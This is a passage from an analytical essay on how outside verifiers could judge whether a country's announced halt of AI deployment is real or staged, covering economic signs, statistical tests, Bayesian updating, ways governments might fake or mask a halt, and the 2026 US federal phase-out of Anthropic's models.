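- A few projects can dominate the count. In *A Year of AI Disclosure in Critical Packages* (2026), which covers 5,682 widely used repositories, ten repositories account for 41% of the labelled commits. One Microsoft repository had 275 commits by Copilot's agent in February and 28 in March.
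- The choice of projects matters more than the choice of labels. When *A Year of AI Disclosure in Critical Packages* applied the same two tests to different samples, it found labels on 0.54% of commits in 15 large projects and 3.57% in the wider set.
- Searching for one kind of label misses most of the others. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining methods. Looking only for commits made from the agent's own account would have found 3.3% of them.
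- Labels can be wrong. A March 2026 change to Microsoft's code editor credited Copilot with work that programmers had done without it, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. Microsoft later reversed it.

Labels are therefore more useful for catching a false claim than for confirming a true one. If programmers known to live in the halting country keep publishing newly labelled work, some AI is still available to them, though it may be a foreign service or a model on their own machines. But it is hard to know where programmers live. Amplifying could locate only the minority of users who state their location on their profiles, and many Chinese programmers use Gitee instead of GitHub.

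The underlying record is at least hard to rewrite, because anyone can copy a public repository. Archives such as World of Code, which Khosravani and Mockus used, already index more than 180 million repositories, so a verifier of an American halt would not have to depend on GitHub's owner, Microsoft.

### Users who go abroad

People who lose one AI service look for another. During the September outage, Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok down?* recommended DeepSeek, Gemini and Perplexity. If a whole country halted, many of its users would try services in countries that had not, and those providers would see demand rise. This displaced demand may be the best economic evidence available, because the halting party does not control the firms that record it.

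Providers should count users by country. Suppose that 100 million people use AI every day in the halting country, and 10% of them move to a foreign provider that already has 200 million daily users, 2 million of them from that country. The provider's total rises by only 5%, which could also happen in a good week without a halt, but its users from the halting country rise from 2 million to 12 million.

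A false announcement might also send some nervous users to foreign services, but most would presumably come back once they noticed the domestic service still worked. To stage a lasting surge, a government would need to create millions of convincing accounts with a foreign provider, which could check their payments, network addresses and questions. But the provider might exaggerate a surge to impress investors, or keep quiet about users it isn't supposed to serve.

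The evidence is weaker when foreign AI is harder to reach. A government that is serious about its halt may block foreign AI too, and users who get around the block with a VPN will appear to be in another country. The verifier could then look for a surge in VPN use like the one Kreitmeir and Raschky found in Italy. American providers already block China, yet Amplifying found that 13.9% of Codex users who gave a location were there, so some users do get through. If the main AI powers all halted together, few foreign providers would be left to count users, and downloads of open models might be the closest substitute.

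Foreign companies that build on the halting country's models would also lose service. In September the coding tool Cursor blamed its problems on failures of Grok and Claude. Foreign companies would have no obvious reason to help another country's government fake a halt, and their customers would notice the failure.

### Prices

When AI stops doing a job, some customers pay people to do it instead, which raises the price of those people's time. The price can rise a lot even if only a small share of customers do this, because AI may have been doing far more of the work than people were.

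Suppose that human translators handle 1 million words a day in some language and AI handles 10 million. After a halt, customers give up on most of the AI's work but pay people to translate 5% of it. That is an extra 500,000 words, so demand for human translators rises by half. A standard approximation for the resulting price rise is

*q* / (*m* + *n*),

where *q* is the rise in demand at the old price, *m* is how many per cent more work translators offer when the price rises by 1%, and *n* is how many per cent less customers buy. If *q* is 50%, *m* is 0.5 and *n* is 1, the price rises by about a third. All of these numbers are invented, but they show how a small part of the lost AI work could overwhelm a small market.

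Translation is a good market to watch if the halting country has a language that few people elsewhere speak. Freelance programmers compete worldwide, so one country's halt would raise their rates less, and the number of jobs posted from that country would be a better guide. Call-centre work falls between the two, since firms can send calls abroad only if staff there speak the language. Rates for new freelance jobs could rise within days, while agencies with annual contracts would take longer to raise theirs. Foreign marketplaces have some of these prices, and a verifier can get others by asking for quotes.

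The price of AI capacity in countries that stayed open is harder to predict. New customers would push it up, but the halting country's firms would push it down if they stopped renting chips abroad. Providers may also keep list prices fixed and ration service, so slower answers and tighter usage limits could appear before any price rise.

### Overtime and hiring

Workers who lose access to AI can work longer hours, or their employers can hire more people. Both should follow a real halt, but neither has to happen quickly, because workers can also leave some work undone.

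In an experiment that began in August 2025, METR paid 57 experienced programmers to work on their own projects and decided at random, task by task, whether they could use AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and him 20. Another finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Employees have less freedom to refuse work, but those in Oh and colleagues' diary study also postponed what they could.

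The verifier should expect a backlog before much overtime, and overtime before permanent hiring, because a firm will not recruit until it believes the halt will last. Temporary agencies are likely to notice the demand for extra workers first. Job advertisements are easier to collect than overtime records, because they are public and some appear on foreign sites, while overtime records sit in payroll systems. But a firm can easily fake them by advertising jobs it never fills.

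### Share prices and official statistics

Financial data is plentiful and updated every second, but share prices reflect what investors believe, as they did for Italian firms during the ChatGPT ban, so a false announcement can move them too. Trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, but by too little to stand out in a daily total. Company accounts would be better evidence, particularly from firms that a foreign regulator also oversees, but they might not be available for months.

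Official statistics are also slow, and the halting party produces them. Satellite measurements of night-time light can help check reported growth, because places generally get brighter at night as they get richer and a statistics office can't alter the measurements. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared reported growth with night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary under the same title. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%, so a true 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

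An error of that size could hide a halt, because at a true growth rate of 3% the overstatement is about one percentage point, roughly what the earlier forecast expected the American economy to lose. Martinez studied governments that wanted to look richer. A government faking a halt would want to look poorer for a while, and it could understate growth just as easily. A government that had really halted might conceal the damage out of pride. Martinez also found that the overstatement was larger when governments had a stronger incentive to exaggerate, and a halting party would have a very strong incentive to misreport.

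A verifier who has to use official data should start with numbers that another country also records, such as payments to foreign AI providers. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A*, Martinez says that autocracies avoid inflating figures that third parties can check, such as international trade, and inflate public investment and government consumption instead. Satellite images of city lights would not help confirm a halt, because an insurer's office stays lit whether or not AI is sorting the claims.

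### A ranking

The order below is a judgement that assumes a national deployment halt in a country whose AI services foreigners could already use, with some foreign providers still open. If foreigners never had access, only requests from inside the country belong at the top. If every major provider halted at once, displaced demand would rank much lower. Signs that the halting party can change with one instruction rank low even when they respond quickly to a halt.

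| Rank | Sign | What a real halt would do | How soon | Noise in ordinary times | Who holds the data | How easily the halting party could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests to the service | Requests fail | Seconds | Low, apart from outages | Anyone with access | Easily for foreign testers, by blocking them; less easily for testers inside the country |
| 2 | Displaced demand | More users from the halting country at foreign providers | Hours to days | Low if providers count by country | Foreign providers | With difficulty, unless it blocks foreign services |
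| 3 | Customer support waits | Longer queues | Days | Moderate | Anyone who phones | Only by disrupting many firms |
| 4 | Prices of human work that AI had replaced | Higher rates, mainly in local languages | Days to weeks | Moderate | Marketplaces, agencies | With difficulty where marketplaces are foreign |
| 5 | Total public code activity | A fall of a few per cent or much more | Days to weeks | High, with rapid growth | Public, with independent archives | Only if many programmers cut or hide their work |
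| 6 | User complaints | A surge that fades | Minutes | High | Outage trackers | Easily |
| 7 | AI-labelled commits | A fall to near zero | Hours | High | Public | Very easily, by changing a setting |
| 8 | Temporary hiring and job advertisements | More of both | Weeks | Moderate to high | Agencies, job sites | Fairly easily |
| 9 | Price and speed of AI capacity abroad | Slower answers; price could go either way | Days | High | Foreign providers | With difficulty |
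| 10 | Overtime | Longer hours | Weeks | Moderate | Employers | Easily, through employers it controls |
| 11 | Share prices | A fall in firms that rely on AI | Minutes | Very high | Stock exchanges | Easily, by making a convincing announcement |
| 12 | Official output statistics | A small fall | Months | High compared with the expected loss | The halting party | Very easily |

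## Telling the effect of a halt from ordinary noise

Suppose a government says it switched off its country's AI last Monday, and a verifier finds that firms there have since answered 6% fewer customer calls. The halt might have caused the fall, but so might ordinary variation in the number of calls. The verifier has to work out how large a fall ordinary variation could produce, and then how much the 6% fall should change its confidence that the halt is real.

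### The test step by step

1. Choose the sign to watch, the baseline days and the comparison countries, and write them down before looking at any figures from after the halt.
2. Write down how large a drop a real halt should cause.
3. Measure the drop with difference-in-differences, as researchers did for Italy's ChatGPT ban.
4. Use the result to update the belief that the halt is real.

The verifier should fix the comparison in advance, like the forecast, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false result. If the halt had no effect, each comparison would still have a 5% chance of showing one at the usual significance threshold. Ten independent comparisons would have a 40% chance of showing at least one false effect, and ten overlapping ones would have a smaller chance, but still far more than 5%.

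The comparison countries should be ones the halt does not affect, and these can be hard to find. If foreign firms relied on the halting country's models, activity might fall 6% at home and 2% abroad. Subtracting one from the other would give an estimate of 4%, which is too low. If call-centre work moves abroad instead, activity rises in the comparison countries and the estimate is too high.

The verifier can check that the countries normally move in step by running the whole test on an earlier date when nothing happened. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2002), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, surveyed 92 published studies that used the method, mostly to judge the effects of new laws, and found only three that had looked for an effect before the law began.

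### The smallest drop the data can show

Say that difference-in-differences gives a fall of 9 percentage points in calls answered. The verifier then needs the standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance. For one halting country, it is approximately

daily noise × √(1/days before + 1/days after) × √(1 + 1/number of comparison countries).

Daily noise is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the daily movements in a country's figure that nothing else explains. Using more days before and after the halt averages out more of this noise. The 1 in the last factor comes from the halting country's own noise, which adding comparison countries cannot remove. The formula is a special case of one for planning experiments in *Panel data and experimental design* (Burlig, Preonas and Woerman, 2020).

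In an invented example with 5% daily noise, 20 days of data before the halt, 5 days after it and 4 comparison countries, the standard error of the estimated effect is 5 × √(1/20 + 1/5) × √(1 + 1/4), or about 2.8 percentage points.

Researchers usually call an effect significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces an estimate that far from zero only 5% of the time. For a real drop to pass that threshold 80% of the time, it has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than the threshold. The minimum detectable effect is therefore about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which here is just under 8%. With 20 days of data after the halt instead of 5, it falls to about 5%.

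Both figures are somewhat optimistic. The multiplier of 2.8 suits large samples, but Burlig and colleagues use larger multipliers when there are few groups. With five countries, their multiplier would be about 3.5, which raises the 8% to nearly 10%.

The test would probably miss the forecast 1.1% drop in the whole economy. If the halt were real, it would report a significant change about 7% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing had happened. Detecting a drop that small would take about 405 working days of data, more than a year and a half, on each side of the halt. The 27% drop forecast for software would be detectable on the first day, when the minimum detectable effect is 16%. If software output were twice as noisy, detection would take until the second day.

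Adding comparison countries or baseline days helps only a little. Unlimited comparison countries would reduce the minimum detectable effect from 7.8% to 7.0%, and tripling the baseline to 60 days would reduce it to 7.3%. Halving the noise would halve the minimum detectable effect, so a verifier with money to spend should look for a less noisy indicator, for example by adding up calls across many more firms.

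### Noise that lasts for days

The formula assumes that each day's noise is unrelated to the next day's. But a flu outbreak that keeps operators home on Tuesday will probably still keep them home on Wednesday, so the second day adds less information than the formula assumes.

The table gives the minimum detectable effect for the same invented inputs, once with noise that is independent from day to day and once with noise that has a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive days, which shrinks as the days get further apart.

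| Working days after the halt | Unrelated noise | Persistent noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 11.6% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 60 | 4.0% | 6.7% |

A verifier who ignored persistence would also raise more false alarms. With five days of data from a country where nothing had happened, they would find a "significant" change about 18% of the time instead of 5%.

Bertrand and colleagues tested how often difference-in-differences finds an effect that isn't there. They took American women's wages in 50 states over 21 years and invented laws that 25 randomly chosen states had supposedly passed in a random year. A sound test would have found a significant effect 5% of the time, but difference-in-differences found one in up to 45% of cases. This happened because a state with unusually high wages one year tended to have them the next year too, with a correlation of about 0.5. Daily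 economic signs may be more or less persistent than yearly wages, so the verifier would have to measure their persistence in the baseline.

The simplest fix is to average the days before the halt and the days after it separately, then compare the two averages. But Bertrand and colleagues found that this works poorly with few groups, and a verifier has only a handful of countries. They preferred to compare a law's measured effect with the effects measured for invented laws, and a verifier could do the same with invented halts. It would pick many past dates when there was no halt, run the test on each, and count how often a 9-point fall appeared. If one appeared on 20 dates out of 100, a 9-point fall would be weak evidence of a halt. The dates need to be well apart, since two tests that share most of their days also share most of their noise.

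Finding no effect is informative only if the test could have detected one, and the same method can check this. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which reports experiments on prediction markets, adds effects of different sizes to simulated data and records how often its test detects them. A verifier can subtract 5% from real figures after an invented halt and count how often its test detects the drop. It should do this beforehand, so that it knows which forecasts it cannot check.

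Missing data makes the effect of a halt even harder to detect. In simulations for *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), even a study plan that allowed for persistent noise overstated the chance of finding a small effect by 9 to 11 percentage points when 30% of the observations were missing. In a real halt, the firms that stop responding to a verifier may well be the ones in the most trouble, which would hide part of the effect as well as add noise.

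### Other explanations for a drop

The standard error covers only random variation. A halt can also coincide with a confounder, another event that lowers the same figures.

Holidays are easy to account for when the comparison countries share them, as Italy's neighbours shared Easter. But if China announced a halt just before its National Day holiday in October, other countries would not have the same week off. The verifier would have to compare that week with the same week in earlier years, when the economy used much less AI.

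Recessions build up slowly. An economy that shrinks by 0.2% a month relative to its neighbours loses 1.1% in under six months, which is the loss forecast for a complete halt. So a verifier that waits a year and a half to reduce random noise could make a larger error by mistaking a recession for the effect of a halt. It can guard against this by also comparing industries inside the halting country that use a lot of AI with industries that use little. Suppose software output falls by 20% there and 3% abroad, while restaurant sales fall by 5% there and 2% abroad. Software has done 17 points worse than abroad and restaurants 3 points worse, which leaves 14 points that a general slump does not explain. But the second comparison adds noise of its own, and if restaurant sales are as noisy as software output, the minimum detectable effect rises by about 40%.

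The emergency that leads a government to halt its AI may also disrupt the economy. If a model had attacked the country's banks, the banks would be in trouble whether or not the government had really switched the model off. Comparing the country with others would not help unless the model had attacked their banks too.

If a halt is announced in advance, firms may start adjusting before it begins, which makes its effect look smaller. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that on 12 November it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, the coding tool SpaceX had bought. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that this was the longest notice the contract allowed, and it gave Cursor's customers 76 days to find an alternative. If a country's firms used the notice before a halt in the same way, their output might slip from 100 to 94 during the notice period and then to 90 when the AI went off.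 A verifier whose baseline was the month before the switch-off would measure a fall of about 4% instead of 10%. The baseline should therefore end before the announcement, or before the first rumours of one.

Adaptation after the halt has a similar effect. Suppose output falls by 12% on the first day and a tenth of the remaining loss disappears each working day as people find substitutes. With the earlier invented inputs and unrelated noise, the average drop changes with the length of the measurement:

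| Working days after the halt | Average drop | Standard error (points) | Drop ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 7.8% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 5.3% | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 2.0% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The evidence is strongest after a week or two. After 60 days the average drop is only 1.4 standard errors, so a verifier who waited that long would conclude that a real halt had no effect.

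### Two days in November 2026

Of the ordinary causes of disruption, outages look most like a halt. Microsoft 365, which includes the company's email and office software, failed worldwide from 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 until 16:10 the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Microsoft traced the failure to a software defect dormant since July, extra traffic from its Teams chat service, and servers that were already offline. At one point Downdetector was receiving 19,650 reports a minute about five Microsoft services, compared with fewer than 15 on an average Thursday, according to The Daily Jagran's *Microsoft Outage Today* (2026).

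The effects of the Microsoft outage looked much like what a verifier would expect from a deployment halt. Some British hospitals cancelled operations, and some staff went back to paper records. American congressional staff lost a day of legislative work. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Anderson Economic Group of about $7 billion in losses. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) mentions that unrelated problems at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded US flights around the same time.

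Claude then failed twice while Microsoft was still repairing its servers. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* gives the times as 9:58 to 11:58 and 13:09 to 15:38 UTC on 13 November. During the first failure, Downdetector received 2,895 reports about Claude, compared with the usual two, according to Business Today's *Claude outage affects users accessing AI and coding tools*. Microsoft's outage had also broken the connector that lets Claude read a user's Microsoft email and calendar, but Anthropic did not blame Microsoft for the two wider failures.

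Anyone told to expect an AI halt on 12 November would have seen a chatbot fail and offices struggle within a day of that date. OpenAI was due to cut off Cursor's access to its models on the 12th, but it extended the access that day and dropped the plan on 2 December, as *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports (Grok Build is Cursor's new name). An observer could easily have blamed the trouble on a cut-off that never took place.

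Comparing the halting country with others would have removed part of the error, because reports of the Microsoft outage came from 74 countries and territories within about an hour. But the outage began late in the American morning, when much of Europe was finishing work and most of Asia was asleep, and only about 3 in 10 of the reports in the first two hours came from outside the United States. A verifier testing an American halt would have attributed the difference between the United States and other countries to the halt. If the halting country had been in Asia, the fall in American activity would have hidden some of the halt's effect.

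The verifier could exclude days with a large international outage if it sets the rule before looking at the results. Excluding two of the five days after a halt would raise the minimum detectable effect from 7.8% to 9.7%. But the verifier can't exclude every day on which something breaks. In the week after the Microsoft outage, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and Charles Schwab also had failures, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft 365 Down Again?*.

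An outsider also has little chance of diagnosing an AI failure from its symptoms, since the provider's own engineers find it hard. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's records of failures from June 2020 to February 2024:

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people noticed, rather than automatic monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
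| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to fix, in units that hide the real figures | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's mistake could also disrupt an AI service. Of the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, 19.7% ended without anyone fixing them, so a tester whose request fails should keep trying for several days before treating the failure as a sign of a halt. In another 14.5%, the service kept answering but the answers were bad, so a tester who only checked for a reply would have thought it was working normally.

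These records come from one company, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Monitoring has probably improved since. But AI services failed in confusing ways without anyone halting them, so a verifier has to allow for other causes when interpreting a failure.

### From a measurement to a belief

In the last step of the test, the verifier updates its belief that the halt is real using a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the halt is real than if it is faked. The verifier converts its starting belief to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back to a percentage. A verifier with no idea whether the halt is real starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1.

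Suppose visible disruption has a probability of 0.8 if the halt is real and 0.2 if it is faked. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so seeing disruption raises the probability that the halt is real from 50% to 80%. If the halting party might stage disruption, and this raises the 0.2 to 0.6, the ratio drops to 1.33 and the probability rises only to 57%.

Where dependence on AI is low, a verifier will probably see no disruption, whether the halt is real or fake. If disruption has a probability of 0.15 after a real halt and 0.05 after a fake one, then the probabilities of no disruption are 0.85 and 0.95. The likelihood ratio is 0.89, so a verifier who sees no disruption learns almost nothing, and their belief that the halt is real falls only from 50% to 47%.

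| Case | Disruption if real | Disruption if faked | Belief after seeing disruption | Belief after seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No staging | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| Possible staging | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% | 33% |
| Low dependence | 0.15 | 0.05 | 75% | 47% |

Disruption in a country with low dependence would be quite good evidence, but the verifier would rarely see any, even after a real halt.

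A verifier's conclusion depends as much on their starting belief as on the evidence. If they give a rival's announcement a 10% chance of being true, and then see disruption that is four times as likely with a real halt as without one, they should raise that chance to only 31%. Two officials who agree on every measurement can disagree about the halt if they started with different levels of trust in the rival.

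The verifier can use its invented halts to estimate the probability of disruption after a fake halt. If noise were the only cause of false alarms, and the verifier had measured it correctly, a significant fall would occur 2.5% of the time without a halt. With an 80% chance of detecting a real halt, the ratio of the two probabilities would be 32, which would raise a belief of 50% to 97%. Holidays, slumps and outages can also cause false alarms, so the verifier should use a figure closer to 20% than 2.5%. When Bertrand and colleagues ran the crudest version of their wage test, it found a significant effect in 85.5% of cases where they had added a real 2% effect, and in 67.5% where they had added none. A significant result from that test has a ratio of only 1.27, which would raise the same 50% belief to 56%.

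The probability of disruption after a real halt depends on a forecast that may be wrong. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a one in four chance that the country depends on AI much less than forecast. With that lower dependence, the probability of disruption would be 0.15 instead of 0.8. The weighted average is about 0.64, so seeing no disruption lowers the verifier's belief that the halt is real to 31% rather than 20%.

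Sorting the evidence into "disruption" and "no disruption" also throws information away. If the verifier has forecast a drop of *d*, measured a drop of *x* with a standard error of *e*, and expects a fake halt to cause no drop at all, the likelihood ratio is approximately

exp[(*x*² − (*x* − *d*)²) / (2*e*²)].

If a halt is forecast to cause a drop of 8% and the standard error is 2.8 points, a measured drop of 5% is not statistically significant. It is closer to 8% than to zero, though, so it gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 in favor of a real halt and raises a 50% belief that the halt is real to about 74%. A measured drop of 2% would lower the same 50% belief to about 11%. A verifier who counted only statistically significant results would ignore both measurements.

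### Signs that move together

A verifier will normally watch several signs, and multiplying their likelihood ratios can overstate the evidence. Two signs that each have a ratio of 4 give a combined ratio of 16, which raises a belief of 50% to 94%. Ten such signs give a ratio of more than a million, far more than evidence about call queues could justify.

Multiplying is correct only if the signs are independent once we know whether the halt is real, and they seldom are. The Microsoft email outage alone could lengthen phone queues, fill complaint sites and delay software releases on the same afternoon, so a verifier who treated these as three separate pieces of evidence would count the same outage three times.

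The ratio for the second sign should take the first into account. Suppose queues have lengthened and, if the halt is real, complaints follow with a probability of 0.9. If the halt is faked, something else lengthened the queues and will probably cause complaints too, say with a probability of 0.7. The complaints then have a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, instead of 4. Together, the two signs have a ratio of about 5, which gives a belief of 84%.

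A formula for repeated measurements gives a rough idea of how much a long list of signs is worth. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI code editing, uses it to allow for running the same task several times. If *k* measurements have a correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

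independent ones. Ten signs with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent signs, and a hundred would be worth just under 2. A third sign that moves for different reasons would add more than all of them. Displaced demand is a good candidate, because a recession or a broken email system in the halting country would not send millions of its people to foreign chatbots.

The verifier should not treat the same sign on successive days as independent evidence. If queues are long on Monday and it multiplies its odds by 4, it should not multiply them by 4 again on Tuesday just because the queues are still long. If it did this every day, it would go from even odds to 1,024 to 1 by Friday, when one bad week might explain all the queues.

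## Checking whether disruption was staged or hidden

A verifier who measures a fall in economic activity still has to work out whether the halting party manipulated it. The party may have staged the fall, which would lead the verifier to accept a false halt. Or it may have cushioned the effects of a real halt, which would lead the verifier to reject a true claim. If the verifier requires more disruption as evidence, it will accept fewer false halts but reject more real ones. To reduce both errors, the verifier has to look at which industries suffer, which foreigners notice, and how long the disruption lasts.

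### Four ways to stage a halt

A government could switch off every AI service for five days, invite journalists to film the queues, and then quietly restore access. The country would lose real output during the blackout, but less than in a lasting halt. In the earlier example of adaptation, a halt cut output by 12% on the first day, and a tenth of the remaining loss disappeared each working day. The first five days would then account for 41% of all the output lost in a permanent halt. If 2 percentage points of the loss never went away, because firms had let go the people who used to do the work, a five-day blackout would lose only about 8% of what a real halt would lose in its first year. The more an economy depends on AI, the smaller the loss from a bluff relative to a real halt.

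A five-day blackout can't reproduce the second week of a real halt. If people eventually adapt completely, output in a real halt would still average 5.8% below normal from the sixth day to the tenth. That shortfall is about two standard errors with the noise assumed earlier. The government could extend the blackout to cover those days, but each extra day would bring its cost closer to that of a real halt.

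Withdrawing consumer services while laboratories and the military carry on is harder to detect, because the queues and complaints are real. The halting party loses subscription revenue and annoys households, but it can continue for as long as the public tolerates it. If large firms keep the AI they buy under contract, freelancers and small shops suffer while insurers and software companies work at their usual speed. A real halt would disrupt large firms more, since they use AI more. If the government cuts off large firms too, the economic evidence will match a real halt in every industry, even though the laboratories are still running.

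Faking complaints is the easiest way to stage disruption. Downdetector received fewer than 3,000 reports of Claude's first failure on 13 November 2026, and fifty people filing one a minute could match that in an hour, unless the site filtered them out. Falsifying official statistics takes only an instruction to a statistics office, and a government can keep doing it for years. But neither method changes evidence that a verifier collects independently of the halting party, such as how quickly a bank answers the phone.

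Finally, a government could claim that an unrelated outage or slump was the effect of its halt. It would lose nothing extra by doing so. Outages arrive without warning, so the government would have to announce the halt afterward, and a verifier can prevent this by requiring it to name the date in advance. If four outages large enough to mislead happen each year, on random days, the chance that one starts within a given five-day window is only about 5%. A slump is easier to use this way because it lasts for months and a government can see it coming. But a slump should mostly hit industries that sell things people can put off buying, such as cars and houses, whether or not those industries use AI.

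### Argentina and Iraq

Governments have made their economies look both better and worse than they were, and other people's records have usually exposed this. In 2007 Argentina's government replaced the officials who compiled the consumer price index, and reported inflation then stayed far below the rise in the prices shoppers paid. Alberto Cavallo's *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013) uses prices from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries, collected between October 2007 and March 2011, to build a price index for each country. The indexes roughly matched official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but Argentina's showed inflation nearly three times the official rate.

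The other four countries made the result convincing, because without them the government could have replied that supermarket websites are a poor guide to inflation. Exposure stopped informed outsiders from relying on the official figures, but it did not end the deception. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data in 2013, and the figures became credible again only after a change of government at the end of 2015.

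Iraq is closer to a staged halt, because its government wanted the country to look worse off than it was. The United Nations had imposed sanctions in 1990, and evidence that they were killing children was an argument for lifting them. A 1999 survey by Unicef and the Iraqi government found that deaths among children under five in central and southern Iraq had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. In *Changing Views on Child Mortality and Economic Sanctions in Iraq*, Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) compared this with several surveys from after the 2003 invasion, none of which found a rise on that scale, and concluded that the government had rigged the earlier survey.

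Sanctions badly damaged Iraq's economy, which made the false figures easy to believe. An international organisation's name was on the survey, but this did not prevent falsification, because the Iraqi state controlled the territory where interviewers worked. Researchers could correct the record only after that government fell. Cavallo did not need such access, because anyone could read an Argentine supermarket's prices from abroad.

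### Hiding the harm of a real halt

A government that sincerely wants to halt its AI also wants to protect its citizens from the economic disruption, and any relief it provides removes some of the evidence that the halt is real.

A provider could replace a powerful model with a small one that it considers safe. Chatbots would keep answering, so the halt would look false to a tester who only checked for a response. The tester can check for a replacement by sending harder questions. Suppose the powerful model answered 90 out of 100 correctly and the small one answers 60. A score near 60 would fit a replacement, and chance would rarely move the score by more than 10 points. However, a high score is stronger evidence that the powerful model is still running than a low score is that it has been replaced, because a provider that recognises a tester can make a powerful model answer badly.

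A government can use subsidies to hide the revenue that firms lose in a halt, but not the drop in their output. If it pays software firms for their lost revenue, their accounts, payrolls and share prices may look normal while they release less software. The verifier should therefore count software releases, customer calls answered and insurance claims settled, and look for the subsidies in the government's budget.

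Reserve staff can take over the work that the AI did. An insurer that used AI to sort 10,000 claims a day would need 200 clerks if each could sort 50. It would have to recruit and train them before the halt, when it had nothing for them to do. A party faking a halt would have no use for idle clerks, so hiring them is some evidence that the party means to halt, as long as it lets the verifier see the payroll.

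Exemptions for hospitals and power grids keep AI running where losing it would be most dangerous and often most visible. They also make cheating easier to hide, because some AI traffic remains legitimate. An honest government can reduce the confusion by publishing the exemptions before the halt, so that the verifier knows where to expect no disruption.

### The order to stop using Claude

In 2026 the US government tried to stop using Anthropic's models, and the attempt involved older replacement models and exemptions. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In a post on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for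 the Northern District of California, 2026) reproduces the post in full.

Some civilian departments switched within days. *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the State Department moving its internal chatbot, StateChat, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the health department pointing its staff to ChatGPT and Gemini. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available* adds that StateChat had been running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that after the switch its information stopped at May 2024. A diplomat could have noticed the change by asking about anything more recent, but the public would not have noticed it.

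The Pentagon took much longer. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that the military was still using Anthropic's models in the war against Iran. An internal memo of 6 March allowed use to continue past six months "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). CBS News reported that only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant an exemption.

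The deadline also moved. The defence secretary originally gave six months, which would have ended on 27 August. The March memo gave 180 days, to 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, moving the deadline to 29 September. In *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), Breaking Defense worked out these dates from the memos and noted that contractors may not know which of their programs rely on Anthropic, because software companies build on one another's products.

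Many of the people who had to carry out the order did not want to. Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a report in Air Force Times (2026). Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the two sides would settle. Others complied, and some went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. The head of one contractor said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. To an outside observer, these delays would have looked much like cheating, although none of these people was trying to deceive a foreign government.

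Officials then gave accounts that are hard to reconcile with those of people who knew the systems. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other providers. He said all the work on Maven, the military's main platform for intelligence data, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

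Michael had an interest in showing progress. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous and included former officials and contractors, who may not have known about the latest changes. MeriTalk obtained the same official statement for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* but no independent confirmation. Outsiders got their information from leaked memos and interviews. Price, queue or trade figures would not have helped them choose between the two accounts.

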